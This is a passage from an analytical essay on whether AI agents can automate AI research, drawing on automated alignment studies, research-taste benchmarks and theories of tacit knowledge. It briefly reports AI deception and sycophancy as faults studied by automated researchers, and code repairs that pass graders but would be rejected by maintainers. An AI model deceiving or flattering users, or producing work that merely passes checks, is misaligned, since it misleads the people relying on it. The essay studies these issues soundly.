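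In August 2026, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried the approach on a wider set of problems in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Agents had to find training methods and data that reduced each of ten measurable faults in AI models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), without making the model much less capable. The agents' best methods worked, including on a benchmark kept out of the search and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had practised on.

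The agents' best methods beat those devised by 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But as Anthropic points out, the researchers had only one attempt, while the agents could test a method, see its score and improve it. The study therefore does not show how the researchers would have done with the same feedback.

Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results. This seems to conflict with the weak-teacher project, where directions from people helped. Those directions may have helped because they kept nine agents from all trying the same thing, however good each direction was. Wen and colleagues raise this possibility when they ask whether research needs taste or "just diversity". If diversity is enough, a simple program could assign the directions.

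Agents show the same strength on tasks that call only for optimisation. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing all the checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The speedups depend on how inefficient the starting code was, but both models and the person started with the same code.

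Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, set a harder target by comparing models with a strong existing system. Each model had 24 hours, one chip and no internet connection to compress a body of data as tightly as possible. Claude Fable 5.2 got it down to 1.2505 bits per byte, including the program needed to unpack it, at a cost of $443. That is within 0.6% of the 1.2435 reached by the reference system, a specialised compressor called nncp.

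### Anthropic's next-step test

Most research falls between an open question and a fixed score. A researcher has a goal, such as finding out why a training run keeps crashing, and must repeatedly decide what to try next. Anthropic's next-step test covers these decisions. At the 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, the best Claude model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time.

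In a footnote, Anthropic reports the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong. The models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The company ran this test to check whether the judge, another Claude model, favored AI suggestions regardless of quality. The low win rate is good evidence that the judge did not.

The 64% is misleading by itself because of how Anthropic chose the moments. The first test used moments when the original researcher blundered, and most alternatives to a blunder are improvements, so a second researcher of exactly equal skill would win more than half the time. The same person would win less than half the time in the second test, which used moments when the original researcher did something clever. To tell whether 64% is high, one would need to know how often a second human researcher wins at the same moments, which Anthropic does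 not report.

A rough calculation shows how much the choice of moments matters. Suppose that a share *q* of a researcher's decisions are wrong turns and the rest are strong moves. The model's suggestion would then be better in this share of cases:

0.64*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*)

If a tenth of the decisions are wrong turns, the model does better about 24% of the time. It does better more than half the time only if over two-thirds of the decisions are wrong turns, which is an implausibly high error rate for a working researcher. The calculation is only a rough guide, because some real decisions fall between blunders and strong moves, and the 20% is an approximate figure for several models. Still, it shows that the 64% is not evidence that Claude chooses better than the researchers do.

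Showing the judge how each session ended may exaggerate both results. The judge is likely to favor any plausible alternative to a researcher's choice that led nowhere, but unlikely to favor an untested alternative to a choice that worked, even though that alternative might have worked just as well.

The results still suggest that Claude could be a helpful adviser, since it often proposes a better idea when the researcher is going wrong, but somebody would have to recognise those moments. To replace the researcher, Claude would also have to match the researcher's good decisions. Its rising win rate shows progress on the moments when the researcher is going wrong, but Anthropic gives no such trend for those when the researcher decides well.

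### Why a score helps, and when it is not enough

A fixed score lets an agent replace judgement with trial and error. Judgement is largely the ability to predict which idea will work before testing it, and an agent has much less need to predict if it can try hundreds of ideas cheaply and reliably tell which did best. In the weak-teacher project, each training run took less than two hours and an hour of an agent's work cost about $22, so a bad idea wasted little time or money.

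Many decisions in the research loop lack these conditions. For example, to test the researcher's suspicion that a language model learns better if the easy passages come first, an agent could try a hundred orderings of the text on small models and keep the one with the lowest error. The agent could not learn from the score whether the effect would survive in a model a thousand times larger, and a laboratory cannot train its largest model a hundred times to find out. The score also would not show whether the chips would have been better used on another question.

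Even a reliable score does not guarantee success. Epoch AI's test reliably measured the models' methods against the gain from the human method, and they achieved only 15% and 2% of it. METR (2026) had a similar result in July, after spending more than $10,000 on agents trying to improve the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. The agents gained little. When the AI company Prime Intellect ran agents on an optimisation task with no internet access, models differed widely in which experiments they chose and how they interpreted noisy results. None produced a fundamentally new method, and the best solutions combined elements similar to ones already in the literature.

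A fixed goal and score therefore seem to help most when agents can reach a good answer by combining and adjusting known techniques. When progress needs a new idea, or when people have already found most of the easy improvements, agents can work for a long time and gain very little. Anthropic argues that most AI progress is incremental, which suits the agents' strengths, but even incremental work gets harder as the obvious improvements run out.

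OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without help in its everyday work. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Writing code is usually easier to check than research, so a lack of clear feedback cannot explain every failure.

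Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the newest, on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of general capabilities.

### Whether models can learn research judgement

Anthropic suggests that models may learn research taste the way they learned to explain why a joke is funny or solve linguistic riddles. They were bad at these tasks and then became good at them, although nobody could write down a rule for doing them. On this view, the failures described above reflect the limits of models in 2026 and will be overcome before long, so they don't prove that people will have a lasting role.

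The main objection is that models have nothing to learn judgement from. Much of their recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the behaviour that scores well more likely. This works best when scores are quick, easy to obtain and correct. In *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*, Naam expects AI to far surpass people in subjects such as formal mathematics, where a computer can check every answer and generate endless practice problems. Naam notes that AI is already finding proofs there, as well as counterexamples that disprove major conjectures. A research direction, by contrast, may take months to succeed or fail, and the outcome may still be due to luck or poor execution.

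According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, the AI researcher spent months tuning the training of a small language model by hand, and an agent then took one night to find improvements he had missed. He concluded that researchers should take themselves out of the loop wherever an objective measure exists. But he does not expect the gains to carry over smoothly to work that is harder to measure, where he finds models are still worse.

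When there is no objective score, expert opinion could serve as one, and researchers have started to collect it. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,099 machine-learning proposals from papers submitted to a conference, each with the reviewers' ratings of how sound the work was. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) is part of a line of work that tries to train models in the taste of particular scientists.

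Expert opinion is noisy. NeurIPS has twice had two separate committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had run the process again. A model trained on such decisions would learn more about reviewers' habits than about which research is worth doing. Training on more reviewers' decisions would average out some of the noise but not a bias that most reviewers share.

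*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how AI-run safety research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, creating false confidence that a model is safe. If graders cannot see an error, training will reward work that contains it. This is a particular danger in safety research because such research often concerns the behaviour of systems that do not exist yet, so its conclusions may not get a real test until after the decision to build them.

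Part of the case for a usable training signal is that agents log everything, including every abandoned approach and the results that led them to abandon it. Human researchers usually publish what worked and leave out the promising ideas that failed. Wen and colleagues propose training later agents on the agents' logs. Thousands of small projects, each with a known outcome, would give a model many examples of successful and unsuccessful decisions.

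AI reviewers might provide another training signal if models are better at judging research than at producing it. In the NeurIPS experiment, the AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts, although the agents writing the papers made poor use of the criticism. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have seemed just as perceptive. The results of TASTE also give little reason to trust current models as judges.

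These arguments partly concern different decisions. When researchers choose the next experiment in a debugging session, they see the result within hours, and laboratories have records of many such choices. Models can probably learn to make these choices well, and the improvement in Anthropic's next-step test suggests that they are doing so. Decisions about what to put into the next full-sized model, or whether to abandon a line of research that has used half the computing budget, are rare and their results are slow and ambiguous, so the objection about missing feedback is much stronger there. The near-chance scores of otherwise strong models on TASTE fit this division, but they show only that general ability does not automatically bring good judgement of proposals, not that a model trained for the purpose would fail.

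Human researchers face the same shortage of feedback. Nobody completes thousands of major projects in a career, yet some people become noticeably better than others at choosing them. So judgement does not require a huge number of scored examples, at least for a learner that gets as much from each example as a person does. Naam points out that today's models need far more data than people to learn the same thing. People also spend years working beside experienced researchers and picking up habits that those researchers may never have put into words, a form of instruction that the tests above barely cover.

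## Why practical know-how is hard to pass on

Frey's condition about know-how applies to tacit knowledge, the habits that researchers pick up from one another without putting them into words. Whether this knowledge can pass through digital channels depends on why it is unwritten. Know-how that people could describe but haven't bothered to should be much easier to send than know-how that nobody can describe.

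### What Polanyi claimed

The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. His book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes this line along with his first example, that people can recognize a face they know among a million others but usually cannot say how.

Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, explained why practical know-how is hard to pass on. Cyclists attend to the ride as a whole and rely on many small muscular movements, which they notice mainly through their effect on the ride. If they turned their full attention to the movements, they could no longer ride, just as a batsman who watches the bat misses the ball. Polanyi thought intellectual skills work the same way. Medical students can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but they cannot use the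 list until they have practised applying it to patients.

Polanyi accepted that people can teach skills, and that studies of movement can reveal part of what a skilled person does and help with training. But he thought a teacher's instructions are incomplete, so pupils have to keep trying until they discover what the teacher could not tell them.

Polanyi also argued that all knowledge depends on tacit knowing, because a statement is useless to someone who does not understand it, and understanding is tacit. If so, no text can by itself teach a skill to a reader who has no prior understanding. But a learner that already understands most of a subject may need very little text, and the argument does not require the learner to be a person.

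### Collins's study of the TEA laser

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), a study by the sociologist Harry Collins, shows what written instructions leave out by following the spread of a new gas laser from one laboratory to others. Physicists wanted to run gas lasers at higher pressure to get more power, but the electric current then tends to jump through the gas in a single arc instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, solved the problem by sending very short pulses of current across the laser rather than along it. The design is called TEA, for "transversely excited atmospheric". Origin had a working model in 1968 and announced it in early 1970, after two years of official secrecy.

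The laser was fairly small and inexpensive, with equipment costing between £500 and £2,000. Anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. Success was easy to judge, because a laser either works or does not. In the summer of 1971 Collins found two government laboratories and five university departments in Britain that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their staff, and later visited the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain.

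Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried, using preprints and internal reports as well as journal articles. A member of Origin told him that a published article is always enough to prove that you have done something but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it".

Every laboratory that succeeded after Origin had learned from one with a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or an exchange of staff. One visit was often not enough, and the visitors went home, failed, and came back with more questions. Scientists told Collins about two attempts to learn from somebody who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser. Both attempts failed.

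In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins explains one reason that lasers built from a circuit diagram failed. The diagram shows a wire running from a large capacitor to the laser's top electrode, but not how long the wire should be. People working from the diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the wire so long that its inductance, which opposes rapid changes in current, stopped the laser from working. People who had visited another laboratory had seen a metal frame holding the capacitor up beside the electrode, so they built one too.

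*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects to this example because nobody in the early days seems to have known that the short wire mattered, so it is odd to call it something they knew. That is a fair point about the word "knowledge", but it makes the example more important for Frey's argument, because copying passed on a feature that neither the teacher nor the pupil had noticed. Even if Origin's staff had written down everything they knew, they might have left out the wire.

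Builders could also take an instruction too seriously. For a later version of the laser, one laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that it had to be very exact. A British laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make. Meanwhile, another British laboratory had filed them roughly to shape with templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked. Collins estimates that the laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

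The laboratories were competing, so they did not talk openly. Some scientists admitted that they answered a visitor's questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, and the early articles were mainly meant to establish who had been first. The written sources therefore failed partly because people held back, and a willing author could convey more than that failure suggests. Collins also chose a case that suited his argument, since the field was new and the skill involved visible apparatus.

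A second case took much longer. Russian scientists had measured the quality factor of sapphire, which is higher the more slowly a vibrating crystal loses energy. Western scientists repeated the measurements only in the summer of 1999, about 20 years later. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes at least some of the delay to tacit knowledge that had not reached the Western scientists.

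AI researchers have one advantage over the laser builders, because much of their apparatus is software. A laboratory that has another's complete training code also has any details equivalent to the short wire, even if nobody has noticed them. A research paper without the code, like the circuit diagram, can leave such details out.

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Collins later decided that his early work had failed to distinguish three kinds of tacit knowledge. He separated them in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), and his *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* summarises the result.

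Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people can put into words, at least a bit at a time, once someone thinks to ask. It may go unspoken because its holder is keeping a secret or doesn't realise what the other person needs to hear. Collins now believes that much of what the laser builders learned on their visits was of this kind.

Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, and balancing on a bicycle is the usual example. Polanyi himself gave a formula for it, which *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* reproduces. A cyclist who starts to fall should steer towards that side in a curve of radius *r*, where *v* is the speed and *α* is the angle of imbalance:

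*r* ∝ *v*² ÷ *α*

At twice the speed the curve should be four times as wide, and at twice the angle half as wide. No human can ride by calculating this, but Collins suggests that a robot with faster reactions might. Because the obstacle is the speed of human reactions, he counts somatic knowledge as something people can in principle make explicit. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that a robot's success elsewhere does not make the cyclist's own know-how any less tacit. This objection hardly matters for Frey's purposes, because a robot that can ride does not need the cyclist's know-how.

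Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals draw on it. In a passage quoted by the blog Knowledge Problem (2010), Collins says that staying upright on a bicycle takes somatic knowledge, but riding it in traffic takes collective knowledge because the rider has to know what other road users expect, which differs from place to place. Language is another of his examples, because its speakers as a group keep changing what counts as correct. He also uses the example of baking, arguing that a machine can do much of a master baker's work but cannot judge how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable.

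Collins thinks that collective knowledge is the only kind that cannot, in principle, be written down as rules. Other people would keep changing the practice while someone described it, and readers would need to belong to the society to apply the rules to new cases. He qualifies this with "as far as we can foresee" and allows that some genius may explain the social world tomorrow, so his view is a prediction about what people will be able to put into explicit rules. Language models have since become fluent by learning from examples, without anyone first writing down the rules of language.

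In AI research, somatic knowledge probably matters least, since researchers work mostly at keyboards, although the technicians who build chips and data centres may rely on it heavily. Much of the rest looks relational, such as which settings make a training run unstable or which promising idea a colleague tried last year and dropped. Judging whether a question is worth a year's work is closer to the baker's problem, because it depends partly on what other researchers already believe and would find convincing, which changes as the field moves. On Collins's account, this judgement would be the hardest part to codify.

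### Hayek's knowledge problem

Frey uses the phrase "knowledge problem" for know-how that is dispersed, local and often unspoken. This usage combines Polanyi's idea with a separate one from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who was concerned with knowledge that people can easily state. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that central planners could not run an economy well because they would lack "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". He was willing to suppose that a panel of experts could command all the best scientific knowledge, but he thought scientific knowledge was only a small part of what an economy uses.

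One of Hayek's examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling the empty holds of cargo steamers. The shipper could say exactly which vessel has room and where it is going. But countless facts like this are scattered among many people, and most are useless within days. Planners would not know which to ask for. Statistics would not help them, because statisticians produce totals by ignoring differences of place and quality, and a particular decision may depend on those differences.

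Hayek concluded that the person on the spot must make the decision, using prices to learn what they need to know about the rest of the world. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers everywhere use less of it, though hardly any of them know about the mine. Frey's condition that know-how must be fully transferable is therefore stronger than Hayek's argument can support, since people can act on one another's knowledge without acquiring it.

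Hayek's argument is also about where decisions should be made, and it applies to a central machine as much as to a committee. But it gives no reason why the decision-maker on the spot has to be human, since an AI system running the shipping office would have the same information about half-empty steamers. Frey's imagined cameras and sensors would help more with this problem than with Polanyi's, because spare capacity is easy to record. Inside an AI laboratory, much of the local and short-lived information, such as which chips are idle or which run has just crashed, is already on computers. Hayek's problem is more serious for inventions that have to work in a factory or a hospital.

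### Ford, Toyota and industrial clusters

Frey's column, as printed by the Taipei Times, locates Ford's know-how in the factory's routines, tooling, order of operations and everyday problem-solving on the shop floor. Foreign delegations went to see these in person, much as British physicists went to see working lasers. The delegations' visits are good evidence that drawings were not enough. But the visitors also expected to learn something by looking, so the example shows that the know-how was hard to transfer, not that transferring it was impossible. Measuring how much know-how they took home would require knowing what they managed to build there, which Frey does not discuss.

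Frey attributes the difficulty of copying Toyota to its routines and culture, but not understanding these is only one possible reason a rival might fail to copy them. Its managers may know that workers should be free to stop the production line when they see a fault, but be unwilling to let them, or they may lack the workers' trust. Toyota's methods might be easier to introduce with machines than with another company's employees, who had to be persuaded to change their habits.

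Frey's third example, the clustering of firms, has possible causes other than tacit knowledge, including the supply of specialised workers and being close to investors and customers. *Disrupting Science* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) cites studies suggesting that location has, if anything, come to matter more since digital communication spread. This weakens the idea that better communication alone would disperse an industry, but it does not show how much of the clustering is due to tacit knowledge rather than the other causes.

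Chen and colleagues also describe how Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman, whose research led to the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19, met by chance while using the same photocopier. Either of them could have explained their work over the telephone, but they discovered that they had something to talk about through this chance meeting. Part of the benefit of a cluster may come from such meetings, and that part would not depend on know-how that people can't put into words.

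### Remote collaboration and breakthrough ideas

The best quantitative evidence comes from Frey's own research on scientists who work at a distance. Lin, Frey and Wu (2022) analysed 20 million research papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patents from 1976 to 2020, comparing teams based in a single city with teams spread across two or more. *Nature* published the study, *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, in 2023.

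Lin and colleagues measured breakthroughs by a disruption score that runs from −1 to 1, and counted any score above zero as disruptive. A paper scores highly if later researchers cite it without citing the older work it drew on, which suggests that it has replaced that work. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96, while the 2001 paper on the human genome, which extended existing research, scores −0.017.

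| | Papers: same place | Papers: remote | Patents: same place | Patents: remote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share disruptive, raw (remote = over 600 km apart) | 28% | 22% | 67% | 55% |
| Share disruptive, after controls | 20.4% | 19.5% | 58.2% | 56.5% |

Most of the raw gap between distant and local teams is due to other differences between them, such as field, period, team size and who the authors are. Controlling for these leaves a relative fall of about 3 to 4%.

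Lin and colleagues studied what team members did, using contribution statements from nearly 90,000 papers in four journals. The same scientists helped conceive the research 63% of the time when they worked with people in their own city, but 51% of the time in remote teams. They performed experiments about equally often in both. In remote teams, two equally cited authors conceived the research together 33% of the time, but this fell to 23% when a senior author had 10,000 times as many citations as a junior one. In local teams, the difference in citations had almost no effect.

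Lin and colleagues interpret this as a problem of tacit knowledge, because an idea is hardest to put into words when it is new. The pattern fits, but the data record who took part, not whether an explanation failed. A team may instead have settled on its idea before looking for a distant specialist to run the experiment. The exclusion of junior authors is more worrying for anyone who thinks beginners learn judgement from experienced researchers, since beginners at a distance seem to get less practice at choosing questions.

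Chen and colleagues studied a similar question by comparing teams before and after their members split up between institutions. Overall, from 1961 to 2020, splitting up made a team about 2 percentage points less likely to produce disruptive research, a large effect when the average chance is around 10%. But from the 2010s, the penalty shrank and then became an advantage. They attribute the change to video calls, shared documents and similar tools, and found that working in the same place mattered less in countries with better broadband.

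Frey's two papers seem to disagree about the last decade, because Lin and colleagues report a penalty in every period. Different definitions may explain some of the disagreement. Lin and colleagues separated teams by city and counted every score above zero, while Chen and colleagues separated them by institution and counted only the top tenth of scores. In the University of Oxford's *Long-distance collaboration makes scientific breakthroughs more likely*, Frey was hopeful about the reversal, saying that productivity "seems set to surge" as people learned to work remotely.

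If the reversal is real, how much know-how can pass through a digital channel depends on the channel, so Frey's observation that it does not pass in full today is a poor guide to later decades. Even without the reversal, remote teams in the larger study were only slightly less likely to make a breakthrough after adjustment. All the teams studied had trained scientists at both ends, who had acquired most of their tacit knowledge before the collaboration began.

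### Whether codifying is only a matter of cost

In 2000 the economists Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray argued that their colleagues had become too quick to call knowledge tacit. Writing know-how down takes time and money, and people do it when enough others will use the result. Much supposedly tacit knowledge is therefore only uncodified, and could be written down if doing so took less time or money, or if the result were more useful. Some of it may already have been written down. Experts who absorbed a manual years ago no longer open it or mention it, so an outsider who watches them work sees no sign of it.

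This fits Collins's relational knowledge well, and science offers many examples. In *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?*, an essay for the Cosmos Institute, the physicist Iulia Georgescu and the Harvard engineer Venkatesh Narayanamurti point out that researchers often leave out the reason for a design choice because nobody bothered to record it. Unpublished failures survive mainly in people's memories, so part of that knowledge disappears when a postdoctoral researcher leaves or a technician retires. Groups also have little reason to share what gives them an advantage. Georgescu and Narayanamurti suggest that AI-assisted laboratory notebooks could record some of this knowledge. In the economists' terms, such tools lower the cost of codifying, as do the logs that AI agents keep.

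In a 2002 reply to the economists, Björn Johnson, Edward Lorenz and Bengt-Åke Lundvall accepted that people can codify a great deal of knowledge, but argued that they rarely codify a skill completely. The written version is a partial description, and readers need skills of their own to turn it back into practice. Facts and scientific principles lose much less when written down than practical know-how or knowledge of whom to ask. Georgescu and Narayanamurti make the same point about films of laboratory procedures, which are useful where equipment is standard but do not replace doing the work oneself.

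The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Cowan, David and Foray are probably right about most of the know-how that people could write down but have not, and a laboratory determined to remove its researchers would have a strong incentive to pay to have it written down. Frey's argument, however, requires only that some know-how that remains unwritten is important enough to stop the work, and lower costs do not rule this out.

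Collins came across a small test of this in the early 1970s. One published article on the TEA laser was unusually thorough, with scale drawings, photographs, manufacturers' part numbers and instructions for making a special cutting tool. When an American university laboratory set out to build the laser from this article, the staff first telephoned its authors to ask whether the tolerances were correct. After the call, they decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. They still needed an expert's help despite the detailed instructions, but they could get it by telephone.

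## How machines acquire and copy know-how

An expert can use a telephone call to pass on know-how that written instructions leave out. A machine can also learn from records of skilled people at work, or work out the skill itself through practice. Once one AI model has the skill, others can copy it. Frey claims that know-how does not pass in full through digital channels. Even if that is true of some of these routes, it could be false of others, and a machine needs only one route that works.

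### Learning from examples

Machine learning works from examples, so it doesn't need anyone to state the rules of a task. Economists used to think that tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to explain it, protected workers from automation. In an influential 2003 paper, David Autor and colleagues argued that machines could take over only tasks whose rules people can state. Their argument fits software that follows a programmer's rules. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *What will remain for people to do* calls this kind of fixed boundary misguided.

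A language model learns by predicting text. It assigns a probability to each possible next word, and training adjusts the weights so that the word that came next becomes slightly more probable. Suppose the text is a record of an experienced engineer watching training runs, with the measurements on the screen and each decision to continue or stop. To predict the decisions, the model has to learn whatever pattern in the measurements the engineer responds to, even if the engineer would call it a hunch and nobody has put it into words. However, the model can only learn patterns that are in the record, and informal conversations between colleagues usually aren't recorded.

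The best-known evidence that this works outside a laboratory is *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), a study of 5,172 customer-support workers at a large company that sells business software. The workers, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions from small American firms in chats that lasted about 40 minutes. An AI tool built on GPT-3, an early language model, read each chat and suggested replies, which the workers could use, edit or ignore.

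The tool's makers had trained it on past chats labelled by outcome, giving extra weight to those of the best agents. These agents tended to ask more questions before offering a solution, for example, and knew how to calm an angry customer. The company introduced the tool gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could compare agents who had it with agents who did not yet, allowing for each agent's usual performance and experience.

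With the tool, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The less skilled and less experienced agents improved by about 30%, while the most skilled gained little speed and their chats got slightly worse. Agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The weaker agents also began to write more like the stronger ones. When the tool broke down, agents who had used it still worked faster than they had before getting it, so some of the best agents' skill had passed through the model to other people.

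The result shows that unwritten skill can pass through a digital channel, but not how much of the skill passed. *Generative AI in Action (2026)*, a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, found that AI help shortened chats and raised customers' ratings, but customers were just as likely to come back within three days. One possible limit is that the model conveyed the best agents' manner better than their ability to find the fault. In both studies, a person remained in charge of the conversation.

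Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the best agents followed the tool's suggestions more and more, even though this made their work slightly worse. They warn that if these agents stop producing original solutions, later versions of the tool will have fewer good examples of how to handle new problems. A research laboratory could have the same problem if its best researchers habitually accepted whatever the AI proposed.

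### Paying experts and recording staff

When no record of a skill exists, AI companies can pay somebody to make one. OpenAI's Project Mercury reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations, according to *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), a report by Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI. Finished spreadsheets were already available, but they do not show the steps that produced them. News Ghana's *Meta to Track Employee Keystrokes and Mouse Clicks for AI Training* reports that in January 2026 OpenAI was also asking contractors to upload real work from previous jobs after removing anything confidential.

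Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers, but money does not remove every limit. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training tasks for several leading laboratories, told Transformer that the work depends heavily on scarce human experts, such as specialists in attacking AI systems.

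Recording people at their ordinary work is cheaper, and much closer to the cameras and sensors that Frey imagines. In April 2026 Meta began installing software on its American staff's computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots. Meta wanted its models to learn tasks such as choosing from a dropdown menu, according to iTnews' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes*. Its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, had the larger aim of letting AI agents see where staff had felt the need to step in, so that the agents would do better next time.

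The programme lasted about two months. NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI* reports that more than 1,800 employees signed a petition against it and that some feared they were training their replacements. In late June an engineer discovered that people across the company could access the recordings, which reportedly included private conversations. Meta switched the programme off within hours, calling this a suspension, and said participation would be optional if it returned. A manager said in July that the data had not been used in the latest models, while Bosworth told staff that it had been more useful than expected.

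Frey predicted that workers might not share what they know, and Meta's experience supports him. But Meta's staff objected to a visible recording programme, and people also hand over know-how in less noticeable ways. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) describes how an ordinary correction can end up in a model. In its example, a support worker replaces an AI's unsuitable reply with one that makes an exception for a customer in hardship. The system logs both versions, a quality team approves the better one, and the pair becomes training data for the next assistant's model. The worker's judgement remains in the model even if the worker leaves the company, and it is spread through the weights in a way that nobody can reliably undo.

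Workers who want to keep an AI from learning their know-how would have to stop correcting it. Ekelhart and colleagues point out that this may mean giving up the tools their work is organised around. AI researchers would find it especially hard to withhold their know-how. At Anthropic, for instance, people direct and correct Claude on most of the research, and each correction could serve as an example of research judgement.

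### What European law allows

Frey's claims about the EU's privacy law and its AI Act are correct as he words them, but neither law forbids collecting know-how in itself.

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) covers any information about an identifiable person, including a log of their keystrokes. Article 5 requires whoever collects it to have a specific purpose and to collect only what that purpose needs. A plan to record everything in case it proves useful would fail both tests. Article 6 requires a legal ground, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the person's rights do not outweigh. Consent has to be freely given, which is doubtful when an employer asks for it. Article 88 lets member states add stricter rules for the workplace.

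Valerio De Stefano, a law professor quoted by iTnews, thought European law would probably prohibit monitoring like Meta's. German courts, for example, allow employers to log keystrokes only in exceptional cases, such as when they suspect a serious crime. The regulation does not rule out a narrower project, which would have a much better chance of being legal. A company could hire twenty experienced technicians specifically to demonstrate a procedure, tell them what the recordings are for, and keep customers and colleagues out of the recordings.

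The *EU AI Act* (2024) is less relevant here because it mainly regulates AI systems and their uses. According to the digital-rights group CDT Europe (2025), the Act's only prohibition that explicitly concerns employment is on systems that infer workers' emotions. The Act also classes systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance as high-risk, and employers must tell staff before using one. A recorder that only gathers training data, without rating workers, may fall outside that class. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since postponed the high-risk rules.

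European privacy law does not apply to most American workplaces. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Yale, told reporters that federal law does not limit the surveillance of workers and that state laws at most require employers to inform them. If a model can learn a skill from recordings made in Texas, the privacy law that protects German technicians from being recorded does not keep their skill scarce.

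### Learning by practice

Through reinforcement learning, a model that can practise can acquire a skill without anybody's know-how, given enough scored attempts. The game-playing system AlphaZero mastered chess this way in four hours by playing against itself.

Suppose a model has to repair a fault in a program. It receives the faulty code and a set of tests that the repaired code must pass. It tries a hundred repairs, of which perhaps four pass. Training strengthens whatever the four had in common, such as reading the error message before changing anything, and weakens the habits behind the other ninety-six, without anyone needing to identify any of these habits.

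Code suits this method unusually well because a computer can run the tests in seconds, restore the original fault exactly and let thousands of copies practise at once, and mistakes do almost no harm. Reed (2026) adds in *The Goodhart Singularity* that code is one of the few kinds of work in which the text is the task itself. The internet has many programs, but for most other jobs it has only descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to learning chess from commentary without seeing any games.

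Even for code, a score can miss what experienced people know. Reed reports that human maintainers would reject almost half of the repairs that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known test built from real software projects. A repair can pass every test and still be clumsy or ignore how the maintainers like things done. Their standards resemble the baker's sense of how imperfect a loaf may be, and training only against the tests does not reward a model for learning them. A laboratory can add human ratings to the score, but then it is collecting know-how from people again.

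Somebody also has to build the practice tasks. Mechanize, which sells them, says an engineer spends about a week on each one to correct a single weakness in a leading model. Reed takes this as a sign that models get good at what they practise and not much else. As models improve, they may be able to build more of these tasks themselves, at least where they can check the answers.

Practice is far slower when it involves physical materials. Robots in an automated laboratory can mix chemicals, heat them and measure the product while software chooses the next experiment. *A multimodal robotic platform for multi-element electrocatalyst discovery* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In three months, the system tried more than 900 chemical mixtures and ran about 3,500 tests in search of a better catalyst for fuel cells. The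 best one, made from eight elements, gave 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium.

Much of the difficulty was in getting the same result twice. Cameras and an AI model checked for small errors, such as a sample slightly out of shape, and suggested corrections. People decided which suggestions to adopt and still did most of the work of finding and fixing faults. Tacit knowledge is likely to matter in this work, since the builders of the early TEA lasers also spent much of their time finding out why a correct design did not work. The machine could search the mixtures because it had a number to improve, but it had far fewer examples of its own equipment going wrong.

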